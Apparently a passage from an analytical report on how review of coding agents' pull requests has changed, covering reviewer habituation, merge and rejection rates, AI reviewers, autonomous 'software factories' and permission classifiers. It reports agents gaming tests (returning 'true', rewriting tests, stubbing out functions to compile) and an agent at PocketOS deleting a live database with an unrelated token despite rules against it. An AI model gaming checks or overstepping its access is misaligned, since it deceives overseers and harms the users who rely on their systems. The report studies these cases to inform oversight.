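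The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that asked for corrections halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the remaining reviews only left comments. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 between the first tenth and the last tenth of each person's reviews. The median time from a pull request opening to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The authors interpret these changes as signs that the queue was growing and reviewers were spending less time on each pull request.

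About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same. The shift toward approval seems specific to agents' work. In January, reviewers in these repositories approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's. By June, the rate for people's changes had dropped to 29.1%, and reviewers were approving agents' changes about ten percentage points more often.

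Yu's team thinks reviewers most likely became habituated, approving changes by reflex after seeing many acceptable ones. They point out that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also had the largest drop in comments. If reviewers had simply learned to trust the agents, the team argues, they would have approved more changes but kept inspecting the code as closely.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults writes fewer comments and approves more often, however carefully they read. Faults may have become less common, since all the agents in the study received updates during 2025 and developers probably learned which tasks to give them. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't distinguish justified trust from carelessness. In its attempt to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the passing of time, experience mattered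 more, which is some evidence that better agents aren't the whole explanation. But experience also teaches a reviewer where a given agent tends to go wrong, so they can check its changes faster without being less thorough.

A follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), makes inattention look less likely. It confirmed the rise in approvals among the same reviewers and analysed 10,104 of their comments. As the reviewers gained experience, their comments did not decline significantly on any of four measures: how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often the comments referred to particular code, and whether they asked for action. The average comment was 17.6 words long at the start and 17.5 at the end.

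Together, the two studies show people writing fewer comments, each about as detailed as before. If reviewers were approving changes by reflex, their comments might also be vaguer. But reviewers could also be checking some changes carefully and approving the rest with little attention.

The Agarwal and Yu studies measure different things, although Agarwal's team presents their trends as opposites because one finds oversight growing and the other finds it weakening. Agarwal's study tracks how often pull requests are reviewed at all, while Yu's data includes only pull requests that someone reviewed.

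Suppose a group of projects merges 100 agent changes a month. At first, people review 50 of them and leave an average of 1.01 comments on each, or about 51 in total. Later, they review 88 and leave an average of 0.79 comments on each, or about 70 in total. Each review is lighter, but people put more total effort into checking agents' work, and the number of changes merged without human review falls from 50 to 12 a month.

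The periods and the people differ too. Yu's data end in July 2025, while most of the fall in unreviewed merges came later. The 400 repeat reviewers were a small part of the 2,494 people in the dataset who had reviewed agents' work. If new reviewers keep arriving and start out as demanding as earlier ones did, the average level of scrutiny can hold steady even as individual reviewers become less demanding.

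Other evidence doesn't suggest that reviewers in general are more lenient with AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al., 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on code written by people. At the companies Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers sent back a larger share of pull requests after agents were introduced, whereas the reviewers Yu studied asked for corrections half as often. Company reviewers usually have to maintain the code they approve, which may make them less likely to become lenient over time, but this is only a guess because the two groups differ in many other ways.

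### Private code and the months after February 2026

All the measurements of the three levels so far come from public repositories, although most activity on GitHub is private. No study appears to have measured the three levels across many companies, but there is detailed evidence from one company.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studies the company whose technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. As AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests, the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the 90% and 68% figures cover the same months, between 24% and 36% of the AI-written pull requests had no human review. It would be 24% if people reviewed none of the handwritten pull requests, and 36% if they reviewed all of them.

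People reviewed many more pull requests than before, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310. People had reviewed 89 of the original 100 and now reviewed about 211 of the 310. The number without human review grew much faster, from 11 to about 99. There were only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, and the load on each roughly doubled.

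Reviewers' approvals without comment roughly doubled and accounted for most of the additional load. Duma's definition would count such approvals as no review, so a study of that company using public methods would have found a much steeper fall than from 89% to 68%. Yet people left about 9% more comments on AI-written pull requests than on others, and took about 20% longer to merge them after the first human review. AI-written changes were also larger, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41 for other changes. Reviewers may have skimmed many changes in order to examine some properly.

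Late in the study, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall was deliberate. Other companies have made similar choices. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that can waive human review for the changes it rates least risky.

*AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), by the monitoring company Faros, uses about two years of records to compare teams as their use of AI increased. According to a summary by the software vendor Hyrax (2026), merges without review rose by 31.3% among 22,000 developers. This figure covers all code, not only agent-written code, and it is unclear whether it refers to the number of such merges or their share of all merges. Hyrax also gives a 34% rise in completed tasks for the same developers. If the 31.3% refers to the number, and total merges grew at a similar rate to tasks, the share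 merged without review hardly changed.

There seems to be no general count of unreviewed merges in public repositories after February 2026. Farrag's data run to the end of September but include only pull requests with a review discussion, so they can't be used to count those without one. The lack of a count matters because agents started about six times as many pull requests in September as in March, according to GitHub. If projects merged the same proportion as before, people would have had to review about six times as many agent changes to keep the unreviewed share at 12%.

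## Whether review stops faulty changes

Reviewers and automated tests stop some of the faulty code that agents write. In 2025, visible faults led popular projects to reject at least one in eight of the agent pull requests they closed. It is much harder to tell how many faulty changes get through, because most studies don't follow changes after the merge. Counting reviews doesn't show whether they work, since a reviewed change can still contain a bug.

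### Review as the control point

Agarwal and colleagues have a theory of how code review shapes an agent's effect on software. They collected 38,709 public articles and Reddit threads that mentioned code review, and used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They used these claims to build, largely by hand, a causal model with 26 factors, such as reviewer skill and the volume of code, and 67 relationships between them. They call review the "control point" for an agent's effect. In their view, whether agents improve or damage a project depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how the team organises review.

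In one path through the model, agents produce more code, so each reviewer has more to read. Some reviewers begin to skim, and others lose the motivation to do the job well. Both groups examine each change less deeply and miss more faults, which then reach the main branch. This can also weaken later reviews, because people learn to review, and learn how their own software works, by reading changes closely.

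Suppose a team receives 100 changes a month, ten of them faulty, and its reviewers catch six of the faulty ones, so four get through. If agents double the output at the same quality and reviewers still catch 60% of faulty changes, eight get through. But if the extra load cuts the catch rate to 40%, twelve get through, three times as many as before.

Other parts of the model make this outcome more or less likely. AI-written code tends to look clean and conventional, which can make a reviewer less careful. The reasons behind the code can also be hard to work out, since no human author had them in mind. But a reviewer who distrusts AI code reads it more closely and catches more faults, though the review takes longer.

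Agarwal's team presents all of this as a theory that still needs testing. Its evidence is what people wrote about review, and early adopters and companies that sell review tools are overrepresented among the writers. Other studies support some steps of the theory. For example, Chen and Stratton found more review work at companies after agents arrived, and Yu's team found that repeat reviewers left fewer comments. The last step, from shallower review to more faults in the software, matters most and is the hardest to check.

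### What acceptance rates can show

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 11,048 closed agent pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. The projects had merged 6,774 of them (61%) and closed the other 39% without merging them.

In the wider AIDev sample, which includes projects with as few as 100 stars, projects merged about 77% of the agent pull requests they closed. One repository, mochilang/mochi, may explain much of the difference. Siddiq and colleagues report that it received 8,913 of the 33,596 agent pull requests in that sample. If it merged them all, the other projects together merged only about 67% of theirs.

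GitHub's more recent figures cover its whole platform. In February 2026, developers merged 83% of pull requests with agent involvement within two weeks, compared with about 86% of others, @IT reports. By September, the rate had risen to 90% for those with agent involvement and was still about 86% for others.

Better agents would raise the merge rate, and so would less careful reviewers. Suppose reviewers merge every sound change and 25 of every 100 agent changes are faulty. If the merge rate is 83%, reviewers catch 17 of the faulty changes and merge the other eight. If agents improve until only 15 changes are faulty and reviewers catch ten of them, the merge rate rises to 90%, and five of the 90 merged changes are faulty. The merge rate also rises to 90% if agents don't improve and reviewers catch only ten of the 25 faulty changes, but then 15 of the merged changes are faulty.

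The merge rate could also rise without any change in the code or the reviewers, if more of agents' work moved to projects with a single developer. People who work alone can merge whatever they asked for, and more than half of recent commits went to new repositories. For example, if solo developers merged 95% of agents' changes and shared projects merged 80%, the overall rate would rise from 83% to 90% when solo developers' share of the changes grew from a fifth to two thirds. That would be a very large shift for seven months, so it probably isn't the whole explanation, but a smaller shift could account for some of the rise.

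Smaller changes may have helped too. In July GitHub released a preview of stacked pull requests, which let developers split a large change into a series of small ones. More than 264,000 people had used them by September. Nachuma and Zibran found that projects were less likely to merge larger agent changes, after controlling for which agent wrote the change and whether anyone had reviewed it.

GitHub could test the last two explanations by publishing merge rates broken down by number of contributors and size of change. To tell whether the code got better or review got laxer, researchers would need a measure of faults that doesn't depend on the original reviewer's decision. Experts could re-examine a random sample of changes merged in February and September without knowing which month each came from. A company could also plant known faults in proposed changes and count how many its reviewers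 catch.

### Why projects reject agents' work

Rejections are more informative than merge rates when the record shows what was wrong. Peralta's team read 353 rejected agent pull requests. Of these, 126 (35.7%) had a visible technical failure, such as a failed test or a comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going stale. The other 117 (33.1%) closed without any visible reason.

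Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejections substantially overstate agents' errors. They are right that many rejected changes had nothing visibly wrong with them, but they group unexplained rejections with those caused by workflow. Among rejections with a known reason, agents' failures make up 53%.

These numbers also give a rough estimate of how much faulty work projects stop. The projects rejected about 37% of the pull requests from which Peralta's team drew its sample. Counting only visible failures, the projects stopped faulty changes in about 13% of all the closed pull requests. The figure would be about 25% if every unexplained rejection also involved a fault. Automated tests caught some of these faults, so human reviewers stopped a smaller share than either figure.

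Other studies give different reasons for rejection because they examined different sets of pull requests. Nachuma and Zibran examined 30 unmerged agent pull requests in a partly hand-picked sample. Ten were rejected because of a disagreement about design, seven because the solution was incomplete, and only two mainly because the code was wrong or the automated checks failed. Farrag summarises one study in which functional failures were the main cause among rejected pull requests with review comments, and another in which the main causes were abandonment by reviewers, duplicates and failing builds or tests. A study limited to pull requests with comments should find more faults and fewer duplicates, because reviewers tend to comment when there is something to discuss.

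Human reviewers can also object to the design of code that passes its tests, since code may do exactly what its author intended and still be wrong for the project.

Peralta's team studied 364 merged pull requests. In 288 of them (79%), the agent did not revise the code after feedback and no reviewer edited it. People visibly shaped the result in only 56 (15%), usually by adding missing tests, fixing the build configuration or enforcing the project's conventions. They seldom corrected the main function of the change.

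Merging without revision is normal for human work as well. In the comparison of 157 projects that Siddiq's team cites, the share merged without revision was 54.9% for Claude Code and 58.5% for people. A merge without revision may mean that the code was right the first time or that nobody checked it. Peralta's team describes its 9,799 pull requests as human-reviewed, but Duma's team found human participation in only 5,350 pull requests across the larger AIDev sample. Many of the 288 may therefore have had no comment from anyone.

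### Security-related changes

Reviewers should be most careful with changes that affect security, and they appear to be. Siddiq and colleagues searched the AIDev sample for security terms, checked the results by hand, and confirmed 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents. Projects merged 61.5% of the closed ones, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests and 79.2% of people's security pull requests.

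Projects merged a smaller share of agents' security changes than of their other changes, and most of that 16-percentage-point gap arose because the two groups came from different mixes of agents. Copilot and Devin opened about two thirds of the security changes, and projects merged only about 55% of those two agents' other changes. Codex opened about two thirds of the non-security changes, and projects merged 86% of Codex's. If projects had merged each agent's security changes at the same rate as its other changes, they would have merged only about 64% of the security changes, so the mix of agents accounts for about 13 of the 16 points.

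Siddiq's team attributes most of the gap to size instead. Among pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions, projects merged security changes as readily as others. Among those with long descriptions, they merged 53.4% of the security changes and 60.2% of the rest. But description length depends heavily on the agent. For vulnerability fixes, the median description was 37 words from Codex and 477 from Claude Code. Grouping pull requests by description length therefore also tends to group them by agent, so the two explanations overlap.

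The time to a decision is better evidence of extra care, because it was longer for security changes from every agent. The median was about 24 hours for Devin's security changes and eight for its other changes, and 18 hours for Copilot's security changes and 13 for its others. But security changes were also larger on average, so part of the delay may be because there was more to read.

Rejecting agents' changes can also leave software vulnerable. Projects merged only 54% of agents' vulnerability fixes, the lowest rate for any kind of security change. Rejection did no harm when the fix was wrong or a duplicate, but a project that rejected a sound fix kept the vulnerability unless someone replaced the fix.

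### The submitter matters more than the measured code

In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether projects would merge a pull request. They fitted one statistical model to 64 features of 33,596 pull requests from agents and another to 6,618 pull requests from people. Facts about the submitter provided 76% of the explanatory power for agents' changes and 69% for people's. The size of the change and its commits provided only about 4% in both models.

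Nearly all of this comes from one feature, whether the account that submitted the change also handled the merge. When it did, the odds of merging an agent's pull request were 5,419 times higher. A person who merges their own submission has already decided to accept it, so this feature partly records the outcome the model is meant to predict. None of the features measured whether the code worked. The results therefore don't show that reviewers care about who submitted a change and ignore what is in it.

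Yoshioka and colleagues found that the same person submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of those written by people. For most merged agent pull requests, then, the only filter was the submitter's judgement, which they may have applied before opening the pull request.

According to Siddiq's team, the median non-security pull request from Codex was closed about a minute after it was opened. Nobody can review much code in a minute, so either the developer had already read it or nobody read it properly. Codex's high merge rate may mostly reflect how often developers submit work they have already decided to keep.

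When other people do comment, they seem to be responding to what is in the change. Each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for people's pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agents'. A long discussion of an agent's change may mean there is a lot to correct. This is compatible with the link Nachuma and Zibran found between review and merging, since maintainers may ignore proposals they don't want and argue about the ones they might accept.

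### What happens after merging

The acceptance studies described so far don't follow the code after the merge. Help Net Security notes that Raida and Hou's work left out reversals, later bug fixes and how well the merged code held up.

In a study of 802 developers published in July, He and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests reached 2.09 times the baseline, while the share merged and the share later reverted stayed flat. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble.

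The flat merge and revert rates are evidence against the most alarming version of Agarwal's path. If reviewers had handled twice the work by approving everything, the merge rate should have risen. If a much larger share of the merged code had immediately broken the product, the revert rate should have risen too. The simpler explanation is that obvious failures were about as common per change as before, though both rates could have stayed flat by coincidence.

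Even if the failure rate stays flat, total failures rise as teams merge more changes. If teams revert two of every 100 merged changes, then at 2.09 times the volume they revert about four in the time they used to revert two. Someone has to notice and undo each failure, and users may encounter it first.

Reverts also miss most kinds of fault. Developers often fix a small bug with another change instead of reverting the original, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Teams also revert sound code when their plans change. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome because redesign and other maintenance can cause them too. Because reverts are rare, a real increase can be hard to detect. A rise from 2.0% to 2.5% would mean a quarter more bad changes, but it could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

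Some of the harm may never show up as a failure. Agarwal's team cites a study of open-source projects that use the AI editor Cursor. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026) links the tool to faster work in the short term and more complex code in the long term. Farrag cites a study of one Python project in which agents often ignored chances to reuse existing code. If an agent writes a second version of a function instead of calling the first, both may work until somebody fixes a bug in only one of them, and nobody would revert the original change for that.

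Older research links weak review to more defects. Farrag mentions a 2014 study that associated low review coverage with more defects after release. A 2016 study found a strong relationship between a module's defects and the share of its reviewers who lacked expertise in it. Both studies covered only human changes and report correlations, which may arise because neglected modules get both bad code and little review.

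Agarwal's team cites two studies of agent changes merged without comments, and code quality did not explain the lack of discussion in either. Maintainers may still be choosing which changes to review by their risk, as they seem to when they leave tests unread, but these findings give some reason to doubt that they can recognize safe changes at a glance.

To find out whether review stops faulty changes, researchers would need to trace each later bug or vulnerability to the change that introduced it, then compare changes that had an independent reviewer with changes of similar size and purpose that didn't. They would also have to wait, because faults in the newest code have had the least time to appear.

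### What AI reviewers catch

Many teams hope that AI will review the code that people no longer have time to check. The practitioners in Agarwal's sample agree that automated review is faster but disagree about whether it makes software better or worse. One source claims that CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, catches about 82% of planted bugs with a false positive rate of 15%. Others complain that such tools find style problems but miss deeper ones, such as race conditions, where a program fails only when two operations happen in a particular order.

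Even if the CodeRabbit figures are accurate, their value depends on what the 15% means. If the tool wrongly flags 15% of sound changes, and ten of every 100 changes contain a bug, then it raises about eight correct alarms and 13 or 14 false ones per 100 changes, so a little over a third of its alarms point to a real bug. If 15% is instead the share of alarms that are false, 85% of them point to a real bug. Planted bugs may also be easier to find than natural ones, because whoever plants them has to know that they are bugs.

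AI reviewers look less effective in research on real projects. Agarwal's team cites work that found AI reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests focused mostly on style. Farrag cites a study in which AI review comments led to changes less often than human ones. That rate doesn't measure accuracy directly, because developers may ignore good advice when it comes from a machine, but a reviewer can't stop a faulty change if nobody acts on its comments.

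Human reviewers can also draw on knowledge of the rest of the project. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the proposed change. The true share is probably higher, since Farrag's method misses many such references. For example, a reviewer of an agent's documentation pointed to a more commonly used function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. An AI reviewer couldn't make these comments if it received only the changed lines, but it might if it could search the whole repository.

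Using AI for a first pass is less drastic than replacing human reviewers with it. Agarwal and colleagues expect that a first pass would help reviewers find more faults in the same time by clearing away routine problems. They also warn that people who check only the purpose and overall design of a change don't learn how it works line by line, and may struggle to repair it later even if they reviewed it attentively.

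### When the same model writes and reviews

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one missed. Suppose an agent tests its own work and finds 80 of 100 faults, and an AI reviewer also finds 80% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, the reviewer finds 16 of the remaining 20, and four get through. If the reviewer misses exactly the same faults as the agent, all 20 do. When both checks miss a share m of faults, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that gets past both is

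m² + r·m·(1 − m)

With m at 0.2 and r at 0.5, 12 of the 100 faults get through, three times as many as with unrelated misses.

Errors in writing and reviewing code should be somewhat correlated when one model family does both. A model that wrongly treats a library function as safe when writing code will probably do the same when reviewing it. If it misread the request, it may misread it again, and it may fail to flag a fault because it would have written the same code. A fresh session and instructions to look for faults should help the reviewer catch careless slips, which need not recur, but would help less with mistakes that come from what the model learned in training.

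A model from another company should share fewer of these mistakes, but it will probably still share some because companies train their models on much of the same public code. People's errors can also overlap with an agent's. A developer who gave the agent a mistaken request may approve the result because they still hold the belief that led to the request.

A team can measure the problem by collecting known faults from each model's code and testing several reviewers on them. The reviewer with the best overall score may not be the best choice. In the example above, a reviewer that misses 30% of faults, but whose misses are unrelated to the agent's errors, would let six through, while the one that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5, lets twelve through.

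## Teams that let agents merge and deploy without human approval

A few teams no longer require anyone to read code before it merges. They rely on tests, AI reviewers, comparison with an older program, and the ability to undo a bad change. These safeguards work best when somebody has already recorded, independently of the agent, what the software should do. They don't help when an agent acts directly on a live system instead of changing the code, as one did at PocketOS, a small company, in April 2026.

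### Three projects

Dan Shapiro's five-level scale of AI-assisted programming ends with the "Dark Factory", named after plants where robots work with the lights off. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) places StrongDM, a security software company, at that level. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes StrongDM's rules that people must not write or review code.

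Two other projects come close. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built with no hand-written code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

| | OpenAI's product | StrongDM's factory | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1 million lines, 1,500 merged pull requests | Not stated | 535,496 lines of Zig replaced, about 1 million lines added |
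| Time | Five months | Since July 2025 | 11 days |
| People | Three engineers, later seven | Three founding members | One engineer |
| Human reading of code | Optional | Forbidden | Partial |
| Who merges | Often the agent | Not stated | The engineer |
| Users | Hundreds of OpenAI staff and some outside testers | Not stated | Everyone with a recent version of Claude Code |

All three accounts come from people who ran the projects, and two of their employers sell coding agents. OpenAI sells Codex, and Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

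On Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, an engineer describes a task and Codex carries it out. To fix a bug, Codex starts its own copy of the application, reproduces the problem, writes a fix, and clicks through the running program to check it. It then reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews, and revises the code until they have no more objections. Often it also merges the pull request. Few rules block a merge, because the team would rather correct a mistake later than wait for a person.

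A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per pull request. The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so reading all of the code would have meant over 2,300 lines a day for each engineer, not counting lines that the agents later rewrote. Review was optional, and at that volume people must have read very little of the code.

The main problem Lopopolo reports is gradual decay. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The engineers then wrote their standards into the repository and set background agents to look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo writes that the product sometimes breaks, but he gives no count of the failures. He says nobody knows yet how such a codebase will hold together over several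 years.

StrongDM's account is harder to assess. McCarthy explains the method in detail but doesn't say how much software the team has produced, which customers depend on it, or what has failed in use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, saw a demonstration, which is some independent evidence that the system ran. A demonstration can't establish that the software is safe, and security software needs stronger evidence than most. Stanford Law School's article also argues that the approach upends how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't adequate for it.

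Sumner kept more control than the other two teams. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The whole project used about 50 automated workflows, and about 64 agents were running at once at the peak. The work would have cost about $165,000 at the prices customers pay. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work.

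The process went wrong several times. Early on, agents ran commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the troublesome functions with empty stubs. He responded by changing the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

Sumner also compared much of the old and new code himself, confirmed that the tests were really running, and pressed the merge button. But the change added about 92,000 lines per day of the project, so no one could have read it all. Claude Code began using the new version about five weeks after the merge. Willison found the names of Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that had worked before the port and then broke), and the team had fixed them all.

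### What takes the place of human reading

A test runs a piece of the program and compares the result with what the test's author expected. Bun's suite made nearly 1.4 million such comparisons on one version of Linux alone, and the port had to pass on six platforms. Tests are good at catching changes in behaviour that somebody thought to check, but they miss other changes. One of Bun's regressions cut the number of long file names the program could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests passed, but some real projects exceeded the new limit. An agent had used a temporary number, labelled as such in a comment beside it. A careful reader might have noticed, but the number got through even though two AI reviewers had checked every line.

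Tests also fail as a check if the agent can pass them without doing the work. McCarthy reports that StrongDM's agents wrote code that just returned "true", which passed narrow tests but was useless. An agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code. StrongDM responded by writing "scenarios" that describe what users should be able to do, and it keeps many of them outside the codebase so that the agents can't see them.

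A language model judges the results, and the team measures the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy a user. This measure suits software whose output varies from run to run, but it gives every failure the same weight. If 98 of 100 runs are satisfactory, the other two might have produced a clumsy message or given a stranger access to a customer's database.

When a project replaces an existing program, the old version can serve as a detailed specification. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions, and reviewing agents could compare each translated file with its original. OpenAI's team started from an empty repository, so it had no earlier version to compare with.

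However, checking a port against the original code can preserve old mistakes. Bun's port from Zig to Rust carried over an error that could not occur until the file-name limit shrank. Code that looks identical can also behave differently in two languages. The port put one necessary step inside a Rust check that runs only in developers' builds, so the version users received skipped that step.

StrongDM built imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Drive, to test code against. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour on them and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. But if an imitation gets some rare behaviour wrong, code can pass every scenario and still fail with the real service.

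AI reviewers can find faults in code that compiles and looks plausible. On the Bun port, one spotted that the program would free memory that another component was still using. The reviewer saw only the proposed change, not the first agent's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. That setup makes the reviewer less likely to accept a bad justification, but Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, so the two agents may share blind spots from training. At OpenAI, the review loop ends when the reviewing agents have no objections, which can happen because they all missed the same fault.

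Staged release relies on users to find what the earlier checks missed. The team gives a new version to a small group first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. If a fault affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one person in a group of n runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a staged release that starts with 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of exposing it in that first group. With 50,000 people, the chance is above 99%. Somebody then has to recognise the problem and report it. Ordinary users may never run into a security hole, so a staged release can go smoothly while the hole stays open.

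With automatic reversal, monitoring software tracks crashes and slow responses after a release and restores the previous version if they increase. This limits the damage from faults that appear quickly and have no lasting effects, but restoring old code can't undo a leaked password, a wrong payment or deleted data. Lopopolo's team relies more on quick repairs, which have the same limits.

### How much freedom ordinary users allow

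Many developers let agents act without asking for approval, though most don't run software factories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it next stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

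These stretches are usually short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened a little. By contrast, Lopopolo's team regularly saw Codex work on one task for more than six hours, often overnight.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions up to April and found that each prompt led to about ten actions. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Sessions devoted to operating software, which includes deploying it, rose from 14% to 21% of the total in seven months. The study excluded sessions with no human participant, which make up a substantial share of use, so it probably understates how much agents do alone.

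The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In sessions with permission prompts, users approved 97% of the prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything. People seem to think harder about a proposed approach than about each command in a long series.

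Claude Code used to ask before every file edit and command unless the user chose otherwise. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode, where a classifier blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible and allows the rest. Anthropic defends the change with an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

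The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so a developer guarding a real database would probably do better. The gap between the testers and the classifier is still large, and the testers got worse as sessions went on, refusing only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught six commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks together would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

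Willison accepts that constant prompts wear people out but points to the 11% that the classifier let through. That share matters more as agents run longer and take more actions without a person present. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people may choose manual approval for risky work.

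Agents that run on a hosting platform's servers can start with tighter limits. GitHub, for example, restricts who can approve Copilot's changes and who can start the automated jobs those changes trigger. These rules govern what enters a shared codebase, but an agent on a developer's own machine may also find passwords and access tokens on it and use them on systems unrelated to GitHub.

### The PocketOS deletion

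PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the incident, which the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to 24 April 2026.

An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found credentials that didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. The agent sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database, along with its backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

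The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of the recovery on 27 April.

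Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been restricted. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete anything. He writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens did exist, but admits that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious and led most easily to a token with too much access. Crane and Railway both have an interest in who gets blamed, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting. They agree that the token had full powers and that Railway carried out the request immediately. The same deletion made through Railway's website would have been reversible for 48 hours.

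Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. That text is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may not match the actual cause. Cursor's rules and the project's own instructions both warned against destructive commands, but the agent ran one anyway. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the limits have to be built into the token and the system that receives the request.

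A count of AI-written code would include nothing the agent did that afternoon. It opened no pull request, and its one-line command never entered the repository, so required reviews, passing tests and branch protection could not have stopped it. An agent with a token like Crane's could destroy the live database even at a company where people write every line of code. By Anthropic's own count, Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, but an agent at such a company couldn't destroy the live database directly if its token worked only in a test environment. It could still write harmful code for someone else to deploy.

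The same remedies would protect a customer from a tired engineer or a faulty script. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, however the request arrives. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented this deletion. Railway says it keeps its own offsite backups in case of disaster, and these helped limit the loss, but Crane didn't know for more than a day whether he would get the data back.

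### Tests and tired reviewers

The best argument for removing human review is that fatigue doesn't affect automated tests. Bun's test suite checked more behaviour on every run than a person could check in months, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. But a code reviewer has more time than someone approving a single command and can ask what a change is for. Projects did reject many faulty agent changes in 2025.

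Bun is the most favourable of these cases. Its tests existed before the port, Sumner reports that none were skipped or deleted, and the old program already defined most of what the new one should do. Careful human review of the whole change wasn't a realistic alternative, since Sumner says the team would never have attempted the port by hand. The new version fixed 128 bugs that still occurred in the old one and had 19 known regressions.

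At OpenAI, Codex wrote both the product and its tests, so the same misunderstanding could appear in both. The first independent check may have been a colleague using the software. That risk is reasonable for an internal tool whose users can complain to the people who built it, but much worse for a system that handles payments or medical records. StrongDM saw the weakness in its own tests and moved its scenarios out of the codebase, but outsiders can't tell how well that worked without a record of failures in use.

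Tests are therefore stricter than a tired reviewer at checking behaviour that somebody specified independently of the agent. They don't check whether the specification was right or whether the agent should have access to a live database. Anthropic's experiment is the strongest evidence against relying on human approval, but the company still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

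## How much control over software infrastructure the figures imply

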